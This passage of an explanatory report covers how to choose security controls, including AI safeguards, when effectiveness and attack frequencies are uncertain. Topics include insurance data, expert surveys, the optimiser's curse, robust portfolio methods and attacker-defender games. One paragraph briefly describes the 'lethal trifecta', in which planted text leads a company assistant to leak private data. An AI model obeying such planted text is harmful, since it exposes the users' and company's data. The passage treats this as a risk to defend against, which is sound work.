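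Another weakness of the hardening result is that 96% of companies in the Marsh McLennan data already had hardening, so the ratio depends on the few that did not, and those companies may be unusual. Most companies also cannot buy hardening, the control with the best score, because they already have it.

Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying the ratios because it examined each control separately and companies tend to adopt controls together. Multiplying the five highest ratios would give an implausible 174-fold reduction in incidents.

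The company's later figures are more modest. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) still puts hardening first, but reports that companies that rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Monitoring software on laptops and workstations lowers the chance of a breach by 10% for every additional 25% of machines it covers. If those reductions compound, full coverage lowers the chance by about 34% compared with none. The result for rehearsals suggests that these correlations partly reflect the type of company. A response plan takes effect only after a breach, so it can hardly prevent one directly. Marsh says that planning encourages better security in general, but it may be that careful companies hold more rehearsals.

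Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), which covers the same research, reports that multi-factor authentication is now so common that it does little to distinguish companies. A control that every company has will show no effect in such a comparison, however many attacks it stops. A company that dropped multi-factor authentication because it showed no effect could be making a serious mistake.

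Records of attacks are also incomplete. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputation, and that attackers mostly reveal their successes. Insurance claims are more complete for insured losses, but they don't count the attacks that controls stopped. Without that number, nobody can calculate a miss rate or tell a well-protected company from one that attackers ignored.

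Researchers also study what they can measure, so many results concern settings visible from the internet, which a scan can check without the company's help. Internal controls get much less attention. Security vendors publish some of the studies, including Microsoft's and Google's on multi-factor authentication, and are unlikely to publish a finding that their own product failed. Woods and Seymour find it somewhat reassuring that the best-supported measures, patching and hardening, are hard to sell.

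### Losses from AI systems

No comparable body of evidence exists for guard models, LLM judges or other AI safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, says that there are few data on harm directly linked to AI systems, which makes it hard to check any risk model against experience. Individual cases show how large a loss can be but not how often to expect one. In 2024, for example, fraudsters used a synthetic video of a finance chief to obtain $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

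Insurers might be expected to have better numbers, since they have to set prices. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public documents. For each of the 1,430 combinations, they recorded whether the insurer says it covers the threat, excludes it, or leaves the matter unclear:

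| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear: the policy neither names nor excludes the threat | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not relevant, or no public position | 969 | – |

Eight insurance products are marketed as covering false statements by a model. Munich Re has insured against gradual decline in a model's performance since 2018, but most of the specialised market is new. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025, and Testudo began underwriting in January 2026. Other insurers are withdrawing. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers that use standard forms from Verisk, an industry data company, have been able to add an exclusion for generative AI. One W. R. Berkley exclusion applies to 39 of the 55 threats.

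Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They stress that the count describes what insurers claim in public, and that a stricter reading of the contracts would find much less cover. So a company cannot infer from the existence of a policy that its own loss would be covered, or how probable that loss is.

The company assistant can read private data, take in text from strangers, and send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because planted text can make such a system leak the private data. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covers or excludes the combination. They advise removing one of the three abilities before looking for insurance.

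They also found no product that covers a widely used AI model failing at many insured companies at once. Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, but a fault in one model could lead to thousands of claims in the same week.

The company could learn a little more from a quoted premium than from the policy's existence. In the model by Uuganbayar and colleagues, competition pushes the premium down to the expected loss. A real premium must also cover expenses, profit and probably the insurer's uncertainty, which is large when it has seen few claims. The quote is therefore more likely to be a high estimate of the insured loss than a central one, unless the insurer is selling cheaply to enter a new market.

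### Asking experts

When data are missing, analysts often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI specialists from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

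The participants rated 24 types of risk, each person covering only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody introduces new safety measures, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. Some of the average probabilities of catastrophe were:

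| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With them, five remained above 10% and all were at least 5%.

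The fairly narrow intervals in the table describe how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of such experts. Individual opinions varied far more, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which matters most for expected loss. A precise average can also be inaccurate. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which such specialists assigned much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did.

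The second column of percentages puts a number on the effect of protective measures, but a company cannot use the drop from 21% to 12% to work out the miss rate of any control it might buy. The survey did not define the measures further, so one participant may have imagined strict regulation and another a few company policies. It also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Some of the larger reductions may also have arisen because those risks started higher and so could fall further.

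Murray and colleagues asked narrower questions. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states, and estimated how much AI would help the attackers. In each model,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each necessary step, such as getting in, moving between computers and encrypting files. They represented all this as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each item depend on the items with arrows leading to it. For each step, they asked for the chance of success given that the attacker had succeeded at the step before. This allows for some dependence between steps, which Touzet and colleagues say published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook.

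The researchers took their starting values, for a world without useful AI, from police, security companies, news reports and case studies. Then they asked cybersecurity experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given hacking task from a standard test. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies alone required 50 estimates from each expert, followed by a discussion and a second round of estimates. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts and had one human expert look for implausible values.

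The two methods could be compared on the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences grow when the estimates are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

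The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the value without AI. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should generally give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and range width averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert.

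The extremes of those ranges strongly affect the averages. The study models quantities with a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely number of attacks is 2, the lowest 1 and the highest 21, the mean is 5. Lowering the highest value to 9 reduces the mean to 3, although the most likely number is still 2. Murray and colleagues think something like this partly explains the odd result that espionage by leading states became less damaging when the spies had AI. The language model had given narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages.

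All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk, so better data on one of them would leave most of that uncertainty. The figures also go out of date quickly, since they describe AI as of October 2025 and today's models are far more capable. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts can see which estimates they disagree about, and a rough model is good enough for that purpose.

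### The optimiser's curse

A control can have a high estimate because it is good or because it was overestimated. A company that chooses the controls with the highest estimates therefore tends to pick overestimated ones, and the errors don't cancel out. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten controls would each save $50,000 a year, and a company's estimates of those savings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20,000. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about $81,000, which is about 1.5 standard deviations too high. If the control with that estimate costs $60,000 a year, the company expects to gain $21,000 a year from it but loses $10,000.

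The more controls there are to choose from, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate. With three equally good controls, it is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, and with 100 it is 2.5. These errors also add up across a portfolio. If a company buys the five controls with the highest estimates from a menu of 28 equally good ones, it will overestimate each by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, for a total of about seven.

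The effect is weaker when some controls are much better than others, because the best one is then usually chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler found this in simulations. An error affected some of their original figures, but their correction (2007) confirmed the pattern.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what the company would have expected before seeing it. If it expected savings around an average of m, with a standard deviation of τ, and its estimate x has an error with a standard deviation of σ, the adjusted estimate is

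m + w(x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The noisier the estimate, the smaller w is and the further the estimate moves. When all estimates are equally noisy and the company has the same expectation for every control, the adjustment doesn't change how the controls rank. It can still change the decision, because a control that seemed worth its price may no longer be. When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can change too.

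For example, a vendor's small trial suggests that control A saves $100,000, with a standard error of $40,000. A larger test suggests that control B saves $80,000, with a standard error of $10,000. The company expects controls of this type to save $50,000 on average. Its choice depends on how much it thinks they vary:

| Assumed standard deviation between controls | Adjusted saving from A | Adjusted saving from B |
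|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $74,000 |
| $60,000 | $84,600 | $79,200 |

If controls are mostly alike, A's high estimate is probably luck and B is the better choice, but if they differ widely, A could well be as good as its estimate suggests. The two trials cannot show which assumption is right.

With many controls, the company can estimate the variation in their true values from the results. If the estimates have a standard deviation of $30,000 and their errors have one of $20,000, the true values have a standard deviation of about $22,000, since variances add. Smith and Winkler used this approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. So did a paper on decision trees published a year after theirs, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post by the later paper's author on a statistics blog at Columbia University. The approach needs enough similar controls to make the average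 and the variation meaningful. A guard model, a sandbox and a staff training course are too few and too different. The approach would also lower the estimate for an unusually good control of a new type because the other controls were mediocre.

Laplace's rule is an adjustment of this kind. It gives the same answer as adding two imaginary attempts, one of which succeeds, and so pulls every result towards 50%. If a company knew that similar controls miss 10% of attacks, and gave this knowledge as much weight as 20 attempts, it would add 20 imaginary attempts, two of which succeed. After 50 real attempts without a success, it would estimate the chance of a successful attack at 2/70, or 2.9%. If similar controls miss only 1%, the estimate would be 0.3%, so the same test result would give an expected loss about ten times smaller.

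This adjustment corrects only for errors that differ from one control to the next. If every test used attacks that were easier to stop than real ones, all the estimates would be too optimistic, and so would the average towards which the company moves them. Retesting the chosen portfolio on new cases would reveal the problem only if those cases came from a more realistic source.

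## Choosing a portfolio when probabilities are known only as ranges

Correcting for the optimiser's curse improves a company's estimates, but they remain uncertain. Even though access control stopped all 50 attacks in the test, the true success rate of such attacks could have been as high as 5.8%. A knapsack calculation that uses only the 1.9% estimate finds the best portfolio for that rate, but a different portfolio may be best at 5%.

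What a company can calculate depends on how much it knows. An email provider that filters millions of messages a day can measure the share that contain malicious links and treat it as a known probability. A company with one small test, or with five experts who disagree, can only estimate a range for the probability. It may also face an attack that nobody has listed, like the theft of the overlooked administrator account in the attack-graph example.

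Minimising expected loss works when probabilities are known, and several other methods work when only ranges are known. None of these methods covers an unlisted attack, and widening the ranges doesn't help because the calculation leaves that attack out. The company can prepare for it only indirectly, by keeping some money in reserve or by favouring controls that work however an attack begins, such as the block on outbound traffic in the attack-graph example.

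### Two rules for the same range

Suppose that portfolios X and Y cost the same and the company expects one attack a year, of type 1 or type 2. In units of $100,000, X leaves a loss of 2 from type 1 and 10 from type 2, while Y leaves 5 from either. If type 1 has probability p, the expected loss with X is

2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p,

so X is better than Y if p is above 0.625. If all the company knows is that p lies between 0.5 and 0.9, either portfolio could be the better one.

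The worst-case rule selects the portfolio whose highest expected loss is lowest. The regret rule looks at how much worse each portfolio could be than the best choice for the same p, and selects the one for which this gap, the regret, has the smallest maximum. Both maximums occur at an end of the range:

| Portfolio | Expected loss at p = 0.5 | Expected loss at p = 0.9 | Highest expected loss | Greatest regret |
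|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 |

The worst-case rule selects Y and the regret rule selects X.

The worst-case rule is useful because it guarantees a limit on expected loss. A company that has promised its board an expected loss of at most 5 can keep that promise with Y, wherever p lies in the range. The case for the rule is stronger if an attacker can see the defences and choose the more damaging type of attack. But under this rule, lower expected losses elsewhere in the range don't count. It would still select Y if X left a loss of 0 from type 1 and 12 from type 2, even though the expected loss with X would then be only 1.2 at p = 0.9.

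Some loss is unavoidable whatever the company buys, so the regret rule counts only the part that a better choice would have prevented. That part is at most 1 for X and 2.2 for Y. The rule's weakness is that an option the company doesn't choose can change the result. Suppose a third portfolio, Z, leaves a loss of 6 from type 1 and 1 from type 2, for an expected loss of 3.5 at p = 0.5 and 5.5 at p = 0.9. The greatest regret becomes 2.5 for X, 2.2 for Y and 2.7 for Z. The rule now selects Y instead of X, although neither has changed.

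The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to the ends of the range. If an expert raised the lower end from 0.5 to 0.63, the worst-case rule would switch from Y to X. With only X and Y to choose from and the upper end fixed at 0.9, the regret rule selects X whenever the lower end is above 0.35. A company with little confidence in either end may therefore prefer the regret rule here.

The company could instead use the midpoint, 0.7, which gives X an expected loss of 4.4 and makes it the better choice. This adds the assumption that the two halves of the range deserve equal weight. The company can't choose between the rules from the range alone. The worst-case rule suits a company that must keep its expected loss within a fixed limit, and the regret rule suits one that can absorb a bad year but wants to avoid a large and needless loss.

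### How the rules perform on attack graphs

*Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) applies these ideas to attack graphs. It assumes that the defender knows where each control acts but has only a range for the share of attacks that control lets through. It defines regret as the risk with the chosen portfolio divided by the lowest risk the defender could have achieved.

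In one example, the defender can afford two of four controls. Buying controls 1 and 3, or controls 2 and 4, would leave a path unprotected. Controls 1 and 4 each let through an estimated 40% of attacks, and controls 2 and 3 each let through an estimated 30%. If every estimate could be off by a tenth of its value, controls 2 and 3 are always the best pair. If every estimate could be off by half, controls 1 and 4 might each let through only 20% while controls 2 and 3 each let through 45%, a ratio of 2.25. But every other pair that protects all the paths includes control 1 or control 4. Those controls might let through 60% while controls 2 and 3 let through 15%, a ratio of 4. The regret rule therefore still selects controls 2 and 3, even though another pair could turn out to be better.

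Zhang and Malacaria also propose a new rule, which minimises the product of the risks across many possible sets of values. They compared it with other rules on random attack graphs, using 20 graphs of each size and estimates that could be off by half. They drew 500 sets of values for the rules to use and another 1,000 to test the results. The average chance that the attacker's best path succeeds was:

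| Rule | 50 nodes, 5 layers | 100 nodes, 5 layers | 100 nodes, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest product of risks | 6.2% | 13.6% | 1.9% |
| Smallest greatest regret | 6.3% | 13.9% | 1.9% |
| Midpoint of every range | 7.1% | 15.4% | 2.2% |
| Every control at its weakest | 10.0% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Strongest controls, wherever they act | 41.8% | 49.9% | 11.2% |

The worst-case rule assumes every control is at its weakest, because weakening a control never lowers the risk in this model. The rule did worse on average than using the midpoint of each range, but averages don't show how each portfolio performs in the worst case, which is what the rule is meant to improve.

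The midpoint rule leaves out a control that would not lower the risk at the central estimates, even when the defender can afford it. The regret and product rules avoid this weakness. In another of the paper's examples, the midpoint rule selected two controls when the budget allowed three, while the other two rules added a third as a backup. For one set of values, the attacker's chance of success was 45.5% with the backup and 78% without it.

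The product rule had the lowest average risk, or tied for it, at every graph size. Zhang and Malacaria prefer it because they think a product is more sensitive to high risks than an average is, but this reason is doubtful. Halving a risk halves the product, whether the cut is from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. If one portfolio has risks of 80% and 1% in two equally likely cases, and another has 20% and 10%, the product rule selects the first, although its average risk is 40.5%, compared with 15% for the second.

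Buying the strongest controls without regard to where they act (bottom row of the table) left three to six times as much risk as the midpoint rule. That difference is much larger than the effect of choosing one rule over another. A company that understands its attack paths poorly would gain more from studying them than from changing how it handles ranges.

### Limiting how many estimates go wrong

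The worst-case rule can be too pessimistic because it assumes every estimate is wrong at once. If 20 estimates each have an independent 10% chance of being badly wrong, more than five of them will be wrong only about 1% of the time. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim therefore proposed in 2004 that the planner set a limit, Γ, on how many estimates to assume are wrong together.

Suppose that control i has an estimated saving of vᵢ, which could fall short by as much as dᵢ. The company has to

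maximise Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ − (the sum of the Γ largest dᵢ among the controls it buys)

subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

With Γ = 0, this is the ordinary knapsack problem. With Γ equal to the number of controls, it is the full worst case.

For example, a company can afford two of four equally priced controls. A should save 50 but might save 40 less, B should save 45 but might save 20 less, and C should save 36 but might save 10 less. D certainly saves 30. The lowest savings for each pair are:

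| Pair | No estimate wrong | At most one wrong | Both may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95 | 55 | 35 |
| A and C | 86 | 46 | 36 |
| A and D | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| B and C | 81 | 61 | 51 |
| B and D | 75 | 55 | 55 |
| C and D | 66 | 56 | 56 |

The best pair is A and B if the company trusts its estimates, B and C if it allows for one error, and C and D if it allows for two.

This protection can lower the average saving. If each uncertain estimate has a 20% chance of falling short by the full amount and is otherwise correct, the average saving is 83 for A and B, 75 for B and C, and 64 for C and D. Guarding against one error therefore reduces the average saving by 8, and guarding against two reduces it by 19. B and C would have a higher average than A and B only if estimates fell short at least 47% of the time. A company that can absorb a bad result should therefore buy A and B.

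The calculation takes little more effort than an ordinary knapsack problem. For any number t of at least 0, the sum of the Γ largest shortfalls is at most

Γt + Σᵢ max(dᵢ − t, 0)xᵢ,

and for some t the two are equal. Once t is fixed, each control has a fixed adjusted saving, vᵢ − max(dᵢ − t, 0), so the problem is an ordinary knapsack again. It is enough to try t = 0 and each of the shortfalls. In the example with Γ = 1 and t = 20, A's saving falls to 30 and the others stay the same. The best pair is B and C, worth 81, and subtracting 20 gives the 61 in the table.

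With n controls, this means solving at most n + 1 ordinary problems. *A Note on the Bertsimas & Sim Algorithm for Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems* lowers the number to n − Γ + 2. For 28 controls and a limit of Γ = 5, that is 25 problems instead of 29. A similar method works when the uncertain numbers are the prices of the controls.

Choosing the limit on how many estimates may be wrong is harder than solving the problem. Bertsimas and Sim proposed a formula for the limit that assumes errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. For 28 uncertain estimates and a 5% chance that the actual result falls below the calculated one, the formula gives a limit of about ten. If the company can afford only five controls, a limit of ten has the same effect as assuming that all five estimates are wrong, so the formula doesn't help.

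The errors may not be independent either. If a vendor tested every control against the same outdated attacks, all the estimates could be too high together. A limit of one or two errors would then give false reassurance, and the company would have to treat the shared error as a separate scenario that affects every control.

### Controls in all, some or none of the best portfolios

Before choosing a rule, a company can also find out which purchases don't depend on that choice. Liesiö, Mild and Salo introduced a method for this, robust portfolio modelling, in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (2007). The method extends dominance to ranges, so that one portfolio dominates another if it is at least as good for every combination of values within the ranges and better for at least one.

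The first step is to compute every affordable portfolio that no other dominates. *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation* (Liesiö, 2008) then sorts the projects into "core" ones, which appear in all of these portfolios, "borderline" ones, which appear in some but not all, and "exterior" ones, which appear in none.

Suppose that a company has a budget of 10 and this menu:

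| Control | Cost | Saving | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50–100 | Core |
| B | 3 | 20–35 | Borderline |
| C | 3 | 25–30 | Borderline |
| D | 6 | 40–50 | Borderline |
| E | 3 | 10–15 | Exterior |

Eight portfolios leave too little budget to add another control. To compare two of them, the company can ignore the controls they share. A+B+C dominates A+B+E because C saves at least 25 and E at most 15. A+D dominates B+D because A saves at least 50 and B at most 35. Similar comparisons leave only two portfolios, A+B+C and A+D. Neither dominates the other, because B and C together save between 45 and 65, while D saves between 40 and 50.

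The company can therefore buy A and reject E immediately. A has by far the widest range, but a more precise estimate of its saving would not change the decision, because A belongs in the best portfolio anywhere in that range. Better information about the borderline controls could determine which of them to buy. If a test showed that D saves less than 45, the company should buy B and C, whatever their exact savings. The worst-case and regret rules also favour B and C, so the company has to choose a rule only if it disagrees with both.

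*Robust Portfolio Modeling for Scenarios-Based Project Appraisal* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2005) proposed using the method when scenario probabilities are uncertain. Experts who can't agree on numbers may still agree that one type of attack is more common than another. If type 1 is at least as likely as type 2, p is at least 0.5, which is enough to eliminate some portfolios. For example, a portfolio that leaves losses of 4 from type 1 and 9 from type 2 is better than X against type 2, but its expected loss is higher than X's for every p from 0.5 to 1. It is therefore eliminated, while X and Y remain.

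Liesiö's basic model adds up the values of individual projects, so it would overvalue access control and redaction as a pair, because their savings overlap. An extension corrects this by adding an imaginary project that takes effect when both projects in a pair are chosen, and its value can also be a range. In the test by Moulton and colleagues, redaction could save anywhere from nothing to $7,000 more once access control is in place, so the two controls' separate savings overlap by about $172,000 to $179,000. The imaginary project would therefore have a value between about -$179,000 and -$172,000.

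According to Liesiö, comparing every pair of portfolios is feasible only for up to about 30 projects and may take several hours, so he and his colleagues developed dynamic programming methods for larger sets of projects. They have used the approach to choose products for a telecommunications company and to plan bridge repairs in Finland. At the telecommunications company, staff emailed their evaluations and made the final choice in a workshop. Liesiö argues that the method helps groups agree because a range can include everyone's estimate and the discussion can focus on borderline projects.

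A control's core index is the share of undominated portfolios that contain it, not the probability that it is a good purchase. B, C and D each have an index of 50% in the example, but D belongs in the best portfolio only if its saving is near the top of its range and the savings from B and C are near the bottom of their ranges. The labels "core" and "exterior" are also reliable only if the ranges contain the true values. Narrow ranges from overconfident experts will produce a long list of core controls that later evidence may contradict.

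### How much uncertainty changed the best plan

*Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, from 2017, provides evidence that a few controls can remain good choices when estimates are uncertain. Its example has 10 controls, most with several levels, and 13 vulnerabilities. The researchers varied the effectiveness and cost of the controls, with uncertainty from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and found the best portfolio at each step. Grouping their results by how often a control appears gives:

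| Budget | Controls in every best portfolio | Controls in some of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 3 | None |
| 10 | 1, 3 | 7, 9, 10 |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 9, 10 |
| 20 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 8, 9, 10 |
| 25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |

Controls 1 and 3 appear at every budget, although their levels vary. Uncertainty mostly affected what the company should buy with the rest of the money. It had little effect on mean damage, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Including uncertainty changed the mean by at most 2 points with a budget of 10, and by at most 1 point with 15 or more. Results varied more at a budget of 5, where few portfolios were affordable and a small rise in price could push one over the limit.

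The researchers attribute the stability to a few controls that each cover many vulnerabilities. Several of the remaining controls do similar work, so replacing one with another changes the portfolio without changing the damage much. In such cases, a company need not worry about missing the exact optimum.

However, the study did not vary the probability of an attack on each target or the damage it would cause, and these are the inputs with the least evidence for AI systems. Suppose that control P stops 80% of attacks on a document store and control Q stops 80% of attacks on credentials. The two cost the same, every attack does the same damage, and the company believes that attacks on documents are twice as common. P remains the better choice even if each control's effectiveness could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, so a test that varied only effectiveness would show no change in the choice.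 But if attacks on credentials are actually twice as common, P prevents only half as much damage as Q would.

An uncertainty of 25% is also small compared with a company's uncertainty about a new safeguard. After 50 attacks without a success, the upper limit on the success rate was three times the central estimate. The study also drew its errors around the original estimates, so it shows the effect of scattered errors but not what happens when every estimate is too optimistic.

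### Ranking controls by how often they recur

Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2025), in *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use recurrence to rank countermeasures. They modelled attacks on solar inverters, the Ukrainian power grid and a railway signalling system as networks of linked probabilities. For each system, an optimiser looked for portfolios that make successful attacks and severe harm less likely while keeping the system available. They ran it 100 times, with 10,000 trials per run, and ranked the weaknesses by how strongly the best portfolios addressed them.

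Four weaknesses in the solar system consistently ranked high, including the three directly linked to the inverters' mobile and web app. Huang and colleagues then repeated the runs with different assumptions about how feasible the attack is. The best portfolios stayed fairly stable, but some individual ranks changed, especially in the power-grid case. A company could therefore rely more on the overall portfolio than on the exact order for introducing its parts.

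For the railway, Huang and colleagues compared two scoring systems that give very different estimates. One weakness had a 22% chance of exploitation under the first and 0.3% under the second. The ranks changed, but the calculated probability of a successful attack before any countermeasures was 15.74% in both cases. They conclude that the structure of the network matters more than the scores. The identical result could also mean that these scores barely affect that part of the calculation, in which case it is weak evidence of robustness.

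Repeated runs mainly test whether a random search has found a consistent answer. Runs of only 100 trials produced widely scattered Pareto fronts, while 5,000 trials were enough for consistent ones. But if a control's benefit is overestimated, the control will keep recurring because every run uses the same wrong number. Robust portfolio modelling varies the estimates, so being a core control in that method is better evidence that a control is a safe choice than recurring across repeated runs.

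The study's ranking also gives little guidance for a tight budget, because the model sets no spending limit. The published best portfolios for the power grid and the railway address every weakness almost fully, at 0.95 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranks depend on small differences. Huang and colleagues had no independently verified best portfolio to compare theirs with, and they leave open how far operators of safety-critical systems should rely on such rankings.

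### When to pay for more testing

More testing is worth paying for only if it could change what the company buys. To put a value on testing, suppose p in the X and Y example is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the company considers the two equally likely. X then has an average expected loss of (6 + 2.8)/2 = 4.4 and Y has 5, so without a test the company should buy X.

A test that reveals p with certainty would let the company buy Y if p is 0.5, for an expected loss of 5, and X if p is 0.9, for an expected loss of 2.8. The average is 3.9, which is 0.5 lower than without the test. Losses are in units of $100,000, so the test is worth at most $50,000 to the company.

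Real tests make mistakes. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time and the result is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 5.36 with X, so the company should buy Y. If the result is 0.9, the expected loss with X is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 3.44. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| How often the test is right | Best choice if the result is 0.5 | Average expected loss | Value of the test |
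|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | X | 4.40 | $0 |
| 80% | Y | 4.22 | $18,000 |
| 100% | Y | 3.90 | $50,000 |

The 60% test provides some information about p but has no value for this decision, because the company should buy X whatever the result. To have any value, the test must be right more than about 69% of the time.

These values depend on the company's belief that 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely. A company that knows only the range can still use the greatest regret as an upper limit on its testing budget. With X, its expected loss is never more than 1 above the best available, so learning p cannot be worth more than $100,000.

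Waiting for test results can cost more than the test is worth. Suppose the company's expected loss is 12 a year with neither portfolio in place. Each month without X then costs (12 − 4.4)/12, or about 0.63, which is more than even a perfect test is worth. If the company can switch to Y later at little cost, it should install X now and run the test in the meantime. When there are more controls to choose from, it can install the core ones immediately and test only the borderline ones.

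## Attackers who respond to the chosen controls

In the earlier examples where the company did not know how common each type of attack was, the frequencies did not depend on which controls it bought. An attacker who can observe the defences may choose a different target because of them. The attack frequencies then depend on the portfolio, so the company cannot treat them as fixed inputs.

Suppose a company has two entry points, a breach of either would do equal harm, and 50% of attempts on each succeed. In the past, 80% of attacks targeted the first point and 20% the second. The company can spend its whole budget on the first point, which cuts the success rate there to 10%, or split the budget between the two, which cuts both rates to 30%.

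| Plan | Success rate at first point | Success rate at second point | Overall rate if attacks still split 80 to 20 | Overall rate if attackers choose the weaker point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Spread | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On past frequencies, concentrating wins, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If attackers move to the weaker point, spreading wins.

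Newer data would not solve the problem. A company that concentrates its spending on the first point will be attacked at the second the next year. If it then moves its money there, the attackers can go back to the first. Half of all attacks then succeed every year, as many as with no protection, even though each plan was the best one for the data it used.

### Committing first: Stackelberg games

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. The defender usually moves first in security, because it has to install controls before an attack. If the attacker's gain from attack a against portfolio S is G(S, a), the attacker chooses

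a*(S) = the attack a that maximises G(S, a),

and the defender chooses the affordable portfolio S with the smallest loss from a*(S). The defender can solve this backwards by working out the best attack against each portfolio and then comparing the damage those attacks would do. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, this is the worst-case rule applied to the attacker's choice of target.

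Shukla, An and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems*, apply the method to a simulated model of the New England power grid. An attack cuts off communication with a generator, which makes oscillations in the grid harder to control. Losing contact with generator 9 worsens the study's measure of control performance by 40.7%, generator 8 by 18.0% and generator 4 by 17.7%. Both sides divide limited budgets among nine generators, and an attack's chance of success is

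attacker's effort × (1 − defender's protection),

where each quantity runs from 0 to 1 in steps of a third.

In one case, the attacker has only enough budget for one-third of a unit of effort on a single generator. Without any protection, it would attack generator 9, for an expected loss of 13.6% (a third of 40.7%). The defender has enough budget for one full unit of protection and splits it between generators 9 and 8. The attacker's best response is then to attack generator 4, which is unprotected, and the expected loss falls to 5.9%. For some budgets, either side could do up to 50% worse if it ignored the other when planning.

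If attackers cannot see the defences, the defender can also benefit from being unpredictable. Suppose the company with two entry points can't split its budget and must fully protect one of them. If attackers can see which one is protected, they attack the other, and half of their attacks succeed. If the company instead chooses which one to protect by a secret coin toss each day, half of the attacks hit the protected point, where only 10% succeed, and the overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. Game theorists call such a randomised plan a mixed strategy. It suits inspections and patrols, but Shukla and colleagues reject it for long-term investments because the average result is achieved only over many repetitions.

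### Adversarial risk analysis

A standard Stackelberg calculation assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants and can do. Adversarial risk analysis puts probabilities on these things instead. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, set out the steps:

1. Describe the attacker's decision, including the possible gains, the costs and the risk of getting caught.
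2. Choose a probability distribution for each quantity that the defender doesn't know.
3. Take one portfolio, draw a value for each unknown quantity at random, and find the attack that would suit such an attacker best.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its probability against that portfolio.
5. Do the same for every portfolio, and choose the one with the highest expected utility (a measure of value that can include dislike of risk).

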